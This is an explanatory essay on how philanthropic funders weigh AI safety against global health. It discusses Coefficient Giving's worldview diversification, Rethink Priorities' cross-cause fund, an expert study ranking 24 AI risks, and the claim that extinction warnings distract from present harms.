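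Binder concludes that spreading a safety technique could raise the risk of extinction, because governments and companies that care mostly about their own survival will accept more risk than is good for humanity. An actor that will accept a risk of up to 19% won't launch when the risk is 25%. If new research cuts the risk to 15%, that actor may launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is near 1%. This is a worry for anyone who funds safety research, unless something else makes the technique's users wait.

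## How Coefficient Giving divides its money between worldviews

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, while Binder's counts humanity as a whole, and the two justify very different levels of risk. A foundation that finds both ways of counting reasonable could follow one or divide its money between them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, divides its money. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Most of that came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

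The policy is called worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among several sets of moral and empirical assumptions instead of backing the single best guess. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing looks for measurable gains in people's lives, often among the world's poorest.
- Global Catastrophic Risk aims to prevent unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential. AI safety belongs here.
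- Scientific and Technological Progress supports discoveries and innovations whose benefits build on one another.
- The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to animals.

### The case for backing one worldview

The main objection to dividing the money, which Coefficient Giving itself sets out, is that a foundation can afford to put it all behind its best guess. Investors spread their money because they don't know which share will rise most and a bad bet could ruin them, but a foundation does not go bankrupt when its grants fail.

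In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky compared a good health charity, which could save a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns against cages for hens, which achieved the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. If a hen's year counts as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and if hens don't matter at all, they do none. The two do roughly equal good per dollar only if a hen's year counts about a ten-thousandth as much as a person's. So one is probably far better than the other, in which case a funder who splits the money evenly wastes nearly half of it.

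### Incomparable values

The result of averaging over moral views can depend on the unit of value. Suppose a donor gives even odds to two views about the value of bringing a happy person into existence. On one view it is worth 1% as much as saving a living person, and on the other it is worth a billionth as much. If the unit is a living person, a future person is worth about 0.5% of a unit on average, so one living person equals about 200 future people. If the unit is a future person, a living person is worth either 100 units or a billion, which averages about 500 million. With 100 trillion future people at stake, their existence is worth 500 billion living people by the first calculation and 200,000 by the second, even though the donor's beliefs are the same in both.

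Open Philanthropy described this problem in 2018 with an example about chickens, and thought a similar problem arises for future people. Karnofsky found it more natural to measure in human lives but knew of no principle that justified the choice. Another problem is that some people put present needs first because they distrust speculative estimates about the far future. An expected-value calculation dominated by such an estimate won't persuade them, because it relies on the method they reject.

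Coefficient Giving now thinks the best argument for dividing its money between worldviews is that their values are incomparable. It holds that worldviews can differ on what kind of thing matters, as well as how much. For instance, a person who values the bonds between people living today may not accept any number of future lives as a substitute. The foundation admits that this position is controversial in philosophy. It also accepts that its grants will not do the most possible good by any single standard.

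Incomparability explains why the foundation doesn't give all its money to one worldview, but it doesn't determine each worldview's share. Coefficient Giving sets the shares partly by how credible it finds each worldview, without a precise formula. In 2018, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it expected to recommend at least half of its money for long-term causes and about a tenth for "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that doesn't rely on exotic reasoning. The funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

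### Diminishing returns and the option to change course

A funder who thinks all values are comparable may still want to divide its money, because the best projects in any cause run out. Karnofsky guessed that once a cause like AI safety was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, multiplying its funding by ten would only about double what it achieved.

Suppose there are ten worldviews, and spending $10 million does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting $100 million into the best does 10 units of good, while dividing it equally among all ten does 14. Equal division no longer does more good if the best worldview is at least nine times as good as each of the others. If Karnofsky's rule held at every level of spending, the ideal budget would give the best worldview about 53% when it is five times as good and 99.95% when it is 1,000 times as good.

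AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets under Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious population figure. A funder who accepted that comparison would give almost nothing to health, even with steeply diminishing returns. The division of money between health and AI safety therefore depends mainly on the claim that their values can't be compared, or on doubts about the estimate.

Karnofsky also argued from fairness. If ten people with different values had to agree on how to spend a fortune before learning which of them would have it, they would probably agree that the rich one should spend something on everybody's causes. Under his rule for diminishing returns, the rich person's own cause would get a tenth of the money but still achieve half as much good as it would with all of it, and the other nine causes would gain a great deal.

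Another reason is option value, the benefit of being able to change course later. Berger spent most of his time at the foundation on health and policy, and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In his 2026 letter he wrote that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. By then the foundation had been funding AI safety for a decade. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 at a time. A foundation that had funded only health would have had to build its AI safety teams and relationships from nothing. But this example is a success, and it is harder to see what the foundation gave up to keep other options open.

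### What a year of healthy life may cost

Within global health, Coefficient Giving does use a common measure. Its basic unit, 1x, is the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A programme scores 1,000x if each dollar spent on it does as much good as giving that person $1,000. The foundation values a year of healthy life as much as 100,000 of these $1 gifts, so a programme that saves a healthy year for $100 also scores 1,000x.

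The "bar" is the lowest score at which the foundation will make a grant. In July 2026 it lowered the bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). This raised the most it will pay for a year of healthy life from about $50 to about $100. A vaccination programme that saves a healthy year for $80 now meets the bar, which it would not have done before.

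These scores help show why audits of hiring software would struggle to win a health and wellbeing grant. A $1 million audit would have to do as much good as giving $1 billion to people who earn $50,000. If each unfair rejection costs an applicant $5,000 in income, the audit would need to prevent 200,000 such rejections. That calculation includes only lost income, not the injustice. None of the four worldviews is mainly about discrimination, so the foundation's division between present and future people does not match the one between present and future harms from AI.

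GiveWell, which recommends global health programmes to donors, uses a different unit from Coefficient Giving, and converting between the two requires judgement. In 2025, researchers from both organisations assessed a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving reported in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) that the two teams largely agreed about GiveWell's grants. Their assessments of Coefficient Giving's grants, many of which pay for riskier policy work and research, differed by a factor of about three. Coefficient Giving gave the two teams' views equal weight and updated its estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes from better health. Together, these changes made GiveWell's programmes look 44% better.

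By the new conversion, 1,000x is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell had lowered its own threshold from 8 times the benchmark to 6 earlier in the year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Six times the benchmark is about 1,300x, or $75 per year of healthy life. GiveWell was therefore turning down programmes that did more good per dollar than the weakest ones Coefficient Giving would now accept. When Coefficient Giving decided to spend more on health, it chose GiveWell mainly because the same money would do more good there.

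No such exchange rate links health to AI safety. At the new bar, $1 million spent on health saves 10,000 years of healthy life. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, the same sum spent on AI safety saves them 3,200 years on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. Todd's guess, which is about extinction risk in general, implies 32,000. Health spending therefore saves more years than AI safety on the first estimate but fewer on the second, so an exchange rate based on them would mostly reflect which guess the funder preferred.

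### Two budgets that both grew

Spending on health and on AI safety has risen steeply. The AI and biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Money committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
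| GiveWell's recommendations | About $100 million a year, from a three-year commitment | The same | $1 billion, up from a planned $175 million |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger had warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research.

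The commitment to GiveWell and the projected AI spending are now each about as large as everything the foundation gave in 2025. Growth in one has not required cuts in the other, although each might have grown more without the other. Berger says the foundation still faces some budget decisions in which giving more to one worldview means giving less to another. On the AI side, however, Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. If so, moving another million dollars from bednets to AI safety might achieve little until staff had time to find a good use for it.

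### How beliefs about AI affect the health budget

Coefficient Giving is spending faster on health mainly because it expects Good Ventures and other donors to give much more in the coming years. Saving a life costs less now than it will when those donors are competing to fund similar programmes. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use larger sums. The foundation describes its increase in spending as a one-off and warns that the future money depends on "extremely volatile assets", so it may never arrive.

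That expectation probably also rests partly on AI. Berger writes in his letter that the AI boom seems likely to bring a surge of new philanthropy, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged billions. A fall in the value of AI companies could therefore shrink future budgets for vaccines and bednets.

Short timelines are a secondary reason. If transformative AI arrives safely, it could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health charities. A fixed sum set aside for health would do more good if the foundation spent it before that happened. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the health work, have different timelines, but both accept the general argument. The foundation also mentions that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster.

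AI timelines can change which health programmes look best, as well as how quickly to spend. Suppose $1 million could treat severely malnourished children this year and save 200 lives, which is 10,000 years of healthy life if each child lives another 50 years. The same money could instead improve a group of clinics, which would then save 20 children a year for 20 years, or 20,000 years of healthy life. Suppose also that once transformative AI arrives safely, the children the clinics would have saved survive without them. The figures below use yearly chances of arrival of 1.8%, implied by Karnofsky's 2021 forecast, and 11%, implied by even odds of arrival within six years.

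| Timelines | Treatment this year | Better clinics |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI for 20 years | 10,000 healthy years, at $100 each | 20,000, at $50 each |
| Long: 1.8% chance each year | 10,000, at $100 each | 16,900, at $59 each |
| Short: 11% chance each year | 10,000, at $100 each | 8,200, at $122 each |

The clinics are clearly better if AI timelines are long, but if timelines are short they do less good than treatment and don't meet the $100 bar. A child who dies this year cannot benefit from cures discovered later, so immediate treatment keeps its value however soon AI arrives. If AI instead killed everyone on arrival, an 11% yearly chance of that would reduce the value of both programmes by about four-fifths, because the children's life expectancy would be much shorter. Treatment would still do more good than the clinics.

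The example assumes that the benefits of AI reach poor countries quickly, but they may not. In a 2026 call for research proposals, Deena Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, describes a future in which AI discovers cures quickly but regulators and health services can't keep up. In another, automation closes off the remote work and service exports that help poor countries develop, leaving less tax revenue for health care. In either future, the clinics would remain useful after AI arrived. Other slow projects, such as preparing poor countries to run clinical trials, could become more valuable if there were suddenly many new drugs to test.

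Some people draw the opposite conclusion and favour saving. A contributor to the online discussion *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* argued that advanced AI might leave billions of people without work while raising investment returns, so a donor who waited would have more money when more people needed it. Both arguments could apply, since AI might first raise returns and unemployment and only later reduce poverty.

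### Inconsistent trades between separate budgets

Even without comparing health and AI safety, a funder can waste money by keeping the two budgets apart. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers a foundation that gives each cause a fixed sum every year. Here is a version with invented numbers, where one "unit" is a small reduction in existential risk:

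| | Last $1 million for health | Last $1 million for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 healthy years | 1 unit |
| Year 2 | 5,000 healthy years | 3 units |

Suppose the foundation moves $1 million from AI safety to health in year 1, and moves the same amount back in year 2. If each extra million does about as much good as the last, health gains 10,000 healthy years and then loses 5,000, while AI safety loses one unit and then gains three. Both causes end up better off without anyone deciding how many healthy years a unit is worth, so being unable to compare the two values doesn't justify missing the opportunity.

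The 2018 Open Philanthropy plan proposed treating worldviews somewhat like people who can make deals with each other. For example, one such deal might give long-term causes more money than planned if the risk of civilisation collapsing this century proved unexpectedly high, and near-term causes more if the risk was low. The plan also favoured accepting a modest loss under one worldview for an unusually large gain under another.

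Sempere considers such deals a workaround, because their terms would depend on how well each side bargained. The funder could instead ask how much it values each outcome. He recommends spending more on estimates that compare causes, which he thinks would cost under $10 million, compared with a fortune of tens of billions. But he admits that estimates for speculative longtermist work are very rudimentary, so for now nobody can reliably identify the best trades.

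The foundation can also solve the problem in the example without a trade between causes. The AI safety team could save $1 million in year 1 and spend it in year 2, while the health team spends $1 million of its year 2 budget in year 1, with the same result as a trade. The problem therefore comes from fixing each year's budget, and separate budgets do no harm here if each team can choose when to spend. Open Philanthropy planned to give each part of its budget its own standard for spending now or later, and this year's increase for GiveWell shows that Coefficient Giving will change a yearly sum when its expectations change. The teams still have to predict which year will offer better grants, which is hard for AI safety.

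### Rethink Priorities' common scale

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, attempts the comparison that Coefficient Giving declines to make. In May 2026, it launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks (Rethink Priorities, 2026). Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of the resources effective altruists spent on setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing options across causes.

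Coefficient Giving's model converts every benefit into years of human life. The worldviews differ in how much they count a year of a chicken's suffering or a doubling of income, in their attitudes to risk, and in how much weight they give the far future. The model scores each fund under every worldview, then allocates a hypothetical $200 million, $2 million at a time, lowering a fund's score as it receives more. It repeats the allocation with each of nine methods of combining the worldviews and takes a weighted average of the results.

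If a worldview includes a 20% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, Rethink Priorities lowers the scores of funds that don't work on AI risk by 20%. It therefore treats AI as a reason to give health a smaller share of the money. Coefficient Giving treats AI as a reason to spend the health budget sooner, and a funder could consistently do both.

The common scale makes assumptions easier to see, but people still have to choose them. One reader, Nick Laing, complained that many of the researchers had a background in animal welfare and none seemed to have a special interest in global health, and said this could influence hundreds of small decisions. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that critics could inspect the published assumptions and point to specific mistakes. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it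 divides money among the catastrophic-risk funds, because this depends on very uncertain estimates of each danger. According to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*, the first round of grants came to just over $700,000, so the method has not yet guided spending on anything like Coefficient Giving's scale.

Rethink Priorities' earlier moral parliament tool shows how much the division of money depends on the way worldviews are combined. *Navigating donation dilemmas* (Clatterbuck, 2025) explains that ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis can show how a new assumption changes the result, but is less suited to people who are unsure which assumption to accept. The tool gives each worldview imaginary delegates in proportion to the user's confidence in it. Rethink Priorities filled a parliament with views roughly matching those in a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about two-thirds of them utilitarian,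 and used it to divide money among nine invented projects.

| Method | How it decides | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most support | Catastrophic risks |
| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | Picks the highest average score across worldviews | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Looks for projects that many worldviews rank highly | Shrimp welfare |
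| Approval voting | Looks for broad approval | Several causes, with little for standard global health |
| Moral marketplace | Lets each worldview spend its own share | A wide spread of causes |
| Nash bargaining | Lets worldviews bargain over their shares | Almost the same spread |

The delegates and projects were the same each time. Coefficient Giving's approach most closely resembles the moral marketplace, with some of the bargaining that Open Philanthropy proposed in 2018. Its grants are spread widely largely because it chose this method, which people with the same moral views could reasonably reject. Rethink Priorities averages several methods, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

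### Why 80,000 Hours chose to concentrate

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours faced a similar decision about how to divide its staff's time. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to cover many others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, and wanted to help more people influence its development before laws and norms were settled. It also said it lacked the staff to cover even AI properly.

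80,000 Hours called the decision a bet that might not succeed. It now does little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and it acknowledged that this would leave those areas more neglected. It hoped that others would start new projects in them, and referred readers to existing groups such as Animal Advocacy Careers. Until January 2026, its announcement referred to AGI by 2030. It now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance, and it has kept the strategy.

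Coefficient Giving's reasons for dividing its money apply only weakly to an organisation like 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving says that smaller donors may sensibly focus on one area, since they won't exhaust the best opportunities there. 80,000 Hours had also already settled on a single standard of doing the most good for others over the long term.

How much 80,000 Hours has cut back on other causes depends on the type of work. It has almost stopped producing articles on other subjects, because they take time that writers could spend on AI. Its job board still lists work unrelated to AI, although with a higher bar, because job adverts take very little time. When choosing new projects, the staff ask how much the work would help AI go better, rather than whether it is about AI. An article on preventing engineered pandemics could qualify because AI may make them easier to cause.

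## An expert study that scored 24 AI risks on one scale

Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities compare AI safety with other causes, such as global health, but neither ranks the harms from AI against one another. A funder choosing between hiring audits and control research needs that comparison. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) attempted it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 experts to score 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and misaligned AI, on a single scale of severity.

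The 24 categories come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that now covers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Some lists of this kind don't rank their categories. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), for example, lists them alphabetically because their relative importance may vary with context and time.

### How the panel produced its scores

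Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts can revise their answers but don't have to agree. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading the reasons helps when two people disagree only because they understood a question differently.

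The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America.

For each risk, a panellist divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), to show how likely each level was by late 2030. The risk's mean severity is the average level, weighted by the points. *Severity × Likelihood*, published by MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that led the study, gives an example. If someone gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic, the mean severity is 2.55.

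Panellists did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts undefined and accept that panellists may have imagined different policies.

### Which risks came out highest

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The five risks with the highest mean severity appear below, with two others for comparison. The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm comes from the trade news site PPC Land. The business-as-usual figure for misalignment is the sum of the 9% that remained with mitigations and the eight percentage points they removed.

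| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | Outside the top five | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
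| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident, so the two categories overlap. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

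Even if governments and companies make an effort to mitigate the risks, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for five of them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment (11%). It put every other risk between 5% and 10%. Misalignment was in that range, as were discrimination and loss of privacy, neither of which made the top five for severity.

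Familiar and speculative risks also have similar mean severity scores. False information, a present harm, scores only 0.05 lower than dangerous capabilities. Misalignment scores lower than false information even though the panel thought it more likely to cause a catastrophe, so panellists must also have thought it more likely to do little harm. Their comments suggest this is because some thought AI systems have no goals of their own, while others expected misalignment to be unlikely but rapidly catastrophic. Few panellists may have held a view close to the average of 17%.

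The exact order means little because the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information.

The figures also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for a joint probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but about 21.5% if they were all the same event under different names. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding the figures up.

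### The exchange rates inside the scale

Saeri and colleagues gave panellists a table for comparing harms as different as a death and a data breach. It describes each level of severity for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, discrimination, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech instructed panellists to use the highest level that applied, so a risk that causes severe harm of one kind scores the same as a risk that causes severe harm of all ten kinds.

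Harms at the same level count equally, so the table contains exchange rates. Dividing the financial thresholds by the numbers of deaths gives the implied value of a life:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | About $1 million |
| Severe | 100 to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | From $1 million at the bottom to $10,000 at the top |
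| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | $100,000 at the threshold |

These values don't reflect a considered view of what a life is worth. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, which would have implied $10,000 per life. They raised it after a trial with six experts, partly because cybercrime already costs more than $10 billion a year. The change left a gap between the severe and catastrophic levels, and a loss of $50 billion falls into it.

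US agencies will spend $4 million to save a life. At that rate, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $4 trillion, 40 times the study's threshold. The low threshold makes it much easier for economic harms to count as catastrophic. A panellist quoted by PPC Land pointed out that if 200 graphic designers each lose a year's pay of $50,000, the damage exceeds $1 million, even if society benefits overall. By the same reasoning, two million such workers losing a year's pay would be a catastrophe on the same level as a million deaths. At $4 million per life, matching a million deaths would take 80 million workers. This may partly explain why inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% with mitigations.

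The comparisons between other harms are just as debatable. A leak of identifiable data about slightly more than a million people and a disaster that kills several hundred thousand both count as "severe". So do "apartheid-like conditions", while discrimination is catastrophic only if it amounts to worldwide systemic oppression. Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They argue that any single scale for 24 such different risks will be imprecise.

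### Averaging the levels

Taking the mean of the levels also assumes that every step up the scale is equally important. One panellist who works on AI fairness gave discrimination 70 points for substantial harm and 30 for severe, a mean of 3.3. A risk given 57.5 points for catastrophe and 42.5 for negligible harm would have the same mean.

The two risks differ greatly in expected monetary loss. Suppose a substantial harm costs $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion, all within the study's ranges. The expected loss is then about $307 million for discrimination and $575 billion for the other risk, almost 1,900 times as much. Because the cost rises so steeply with each level of harm, ranking risks by expected loss is nearly the same as ranking them by their chance of catastrophe. Misalignment and environmental harm would both move above false information in that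 ranking.

The choice between these two measures matters for present harms. Suppose hiring audits moved ten percentage points of probability from severe to substantial discrimination, and control research moved ten from catastrophic to severe misalignment. Each would lower mean severity by 0.1, so a funder using that measure would value them equally, while a funder using expected loss would choose the control research. Work on present harms therefore fares better under mean severity than under any of the calculations based on expected lives, but only because of how the study numbers its levels.

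### Extinction and the years after 2030

The scale's top level covers "more than 1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity", so killing everyone scores no higher than killing slightly more than a million people. Suppose one danger has a 20% chance of killing a million people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion. The first is 200 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but the second causes 40 times as many expected deaths. If 100 trillion future people also count, the expected loss from the second is 500,000 times as large.

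Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in earlier tournaments put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, where a catastrophe meant at least 800 million deaths. Most of the difference between those figures and the panel's 21.5% could arise because the tournaments covered much larger disasters. Some of it may arise because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Either way, someone who cares mainly about extinction cannot use the panel's percentages as estimates of it.

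The panel also considered only the five years to 2030. Saeri and colleagues chose this period because it is short enough for experts to reason from current trends but long enough for AI to change a good deal. A dictatorship that took over the world in 2029 would count as a catastrophe, but the centuries of rule that followed would add nothing to its score. Damage that builds slowly, such as the climate effects of data centres' power use, falls largely outside the period.

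If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, which 80,000 Hours thinks is more likely than an earlier date, the panel's 17% estimate for misalignment cuts off before the years when the danger could be greatest. The panel also made its estimates before the progress of 2026. One member expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete software tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours. By July 2026, models were already often completing tasks of 12 to 24 hours.

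### Specialists rating their own subjects

Panellists scored the severity only of risks they said they knew about. This made each estimate better informed, but different people scored different risks. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 100 for discrimination, 106 for privacy and 125 for misalignment. People often specialise in a danger because it worries them, and if specialists in one subject are more worried than those in another, that alone could change the ranking.

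As a partial check on this, Saeri and colleagues also showed the whole panel all 24 risks and asked everyone to pick the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, and the panel was far from agreeing on even the leading choices.

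Three of these five also have the highest chances of catastrophe. The two lists diverge lower down, where overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the panel's concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may overrate well-known dangers outside their own field, or may care about things that the severity scale does not capture. The second explanation is plausible for overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and weaker ties between people. None of the ten kinds of harm in the table is about loneliness, dependence or loss of autonomy, so panellists who worried about these could record them only under headings such as physical harm or human rights.

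The scale treats the welfare of AI systems similarly. AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, but all ten kinds of harm concern people, their institutions or the environment. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and warned readers not to take its low score as a judgement that it is unimportant.

### Likelihood and impact on a grid

Governments also rank unlike dangers, often on a grid that plots likelihood against impact. For the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, officials describe a reasonable worst case for each emergency, such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity network, then estimate its likelihood and the damage it would do. The 2023 edition listed AI as a "chronic" risk, a lasting challenge instead of a sudden emergency, and left it off the grid. An AI-assisted cyberattack could still appear on the grid as a cyberattack. This approach avoids some of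 the overlap between the panel's categories, but it leaves AI as a whole unranked against other dangers.

MIT FutureTech has plotted the panel's results on a similar-looking chart, with mean severity on the horizontal axis and the chance of substantial or worse harm on the vertical axis. Mean severity already depends on likelihood, so the two axes are not separate judgements as they are on the British grid. In the example with a mean of 2.55, the chance of substantial or worse harm is 50%. If every harm above negligible became half as likely, that chance would fall to 25%, but mean severity would also fall, to about 1.8. On a government's grid, the same change would lower the emergency's likelihood but not its impact. Readers of the MIT chart therefore can't tell a rare disaster from a common nuisance as easily as the layout suggests.

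Saeri and colleagues also make a comparison with government practice, arguing that many frameworks for managing risk, such as those for American dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable and probably require action. But a dam engineer estimates the chance that a particular structure will fail, whereas the panel's 10% is an average of beliefs about a very broad category, which could include two million people losing a year's pay. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. The panel's answers are good evidence that specialists are worried about many risks, but weaker evidence that each of the 18 exceeds the limit that regulators apply to dams.

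### Ranking risks and ranking actions

ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by expected harm and then, in Saeri and colleagues' summary, to divide their effort in proportion. That rule can waste money. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 6% chance. If another $10 million would lower the first chance by 0.01 percentage points or the second by 0.1, it would do ten times as much good spent on the second risk, but the rule would give most of the money to the first.

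Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which measures would work, how much they would cost or how easy each risk would be to reduce. The closest evidence is the difference between the study's two scenarios. Mitigations lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, eight for misalignment and five for environmental harm. The larger drop for competitive dynamics than for environmental harm may not mean that competition is easier to reduce, because high risks have more room to fall. For some risks, the measures may also already be under way, in which case extra funding might add little.

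A ranking of separate categories can't show that some risks cause others. In Burnham's article *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's core authors, calls competitive dynamics an "instrumental risk that creates other risks". An agreement that slowed a race between companies might make weapons, misalignment and false information less dangerous, in which case its value would be much greater than its effect on a single row of the table.

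A list of harms also leaves out what would happen without AI. One panellist gave the example of a statistical model that doctors use to estimate kidney function. The model overestimates it for some groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that many of these patients could not get because their insurance does not cover it. A campaign to abolish the model might therefore prevent few deaths, and far fewer than a campaign to correct it or pay for the blood test.

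The panel also judged who should deal with each risk, which bears more directly on what to do. It gave most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. This might persuade a donor to fund groups that press companies and legislators to act, rather than groups that teach people to protect themselves. But each rating of responsibility combines an actor's duty, its ability to help and its part in causing the harm. A regulator with a clear duty but no competent staff could still score high, even though giving it more powers might achieve nothing until it hired some.

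Saeri and colleagues propose another Delphi study, on how effective and practical different measures would be. For now, funders have to estimate this themselves. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. If that also holds for the panel's 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, $1 million would lower the chance by about two in a million. That would save about two lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill a million people, and about 17,000 if it would kill everyone. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save 200 with the same money. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 billion but no deaths, the $1 million would prevent an expected loss of $215,000. The catastrophe would have to kill about 93 million people for the grant to match the health charity, and the panel's scale does not distinguish that number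 from one million.

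## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Public attention may be limited in a way that expert ratings are not. An expert on a panel can give both discrimination and misalignment a high score, but a newspaper has one front page, and a minister may have an hour a week for AI. According to the distraction claim, attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to present harms. If so, a foundation that pays for public warnings about extinction may be undoing some of the good that its hiring audits do.

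The argument is that warnings of extinction cause present harms to get less attention. Journalists, voters and politicians can follow only a few problems at once, and extinction is more frightening than any everyday harm, so it becomes one of those few as soon as someone raises it. Without the warning, they would have paid attention to a present harm from AI instead, such as discrimination. AI companies benefit because lawmakers worry about machines that don't exist yet and leave today's products alone. A product supposedly powerful enough to end the world may also impress investors.

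*Promoting x-risks from AI as a global priority is likely to…* includes a concrete version of the distraction argument from the AI researcher Blake Richards. He said that politicians remember only a few points from a discussion about AI, and that extinction will be one of them if anybody mentions it. That leaves less room for a warning against using biased models in mortgage decisions.

The argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms could be wrong in several ways. News about extinction might push out news about football or taxes instead of news about biased mortgage decisions. It might also make people curious about what else AI does. And frightened voters might demand regulation that costs AI companies money.

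### The letters of 2023 and the replies

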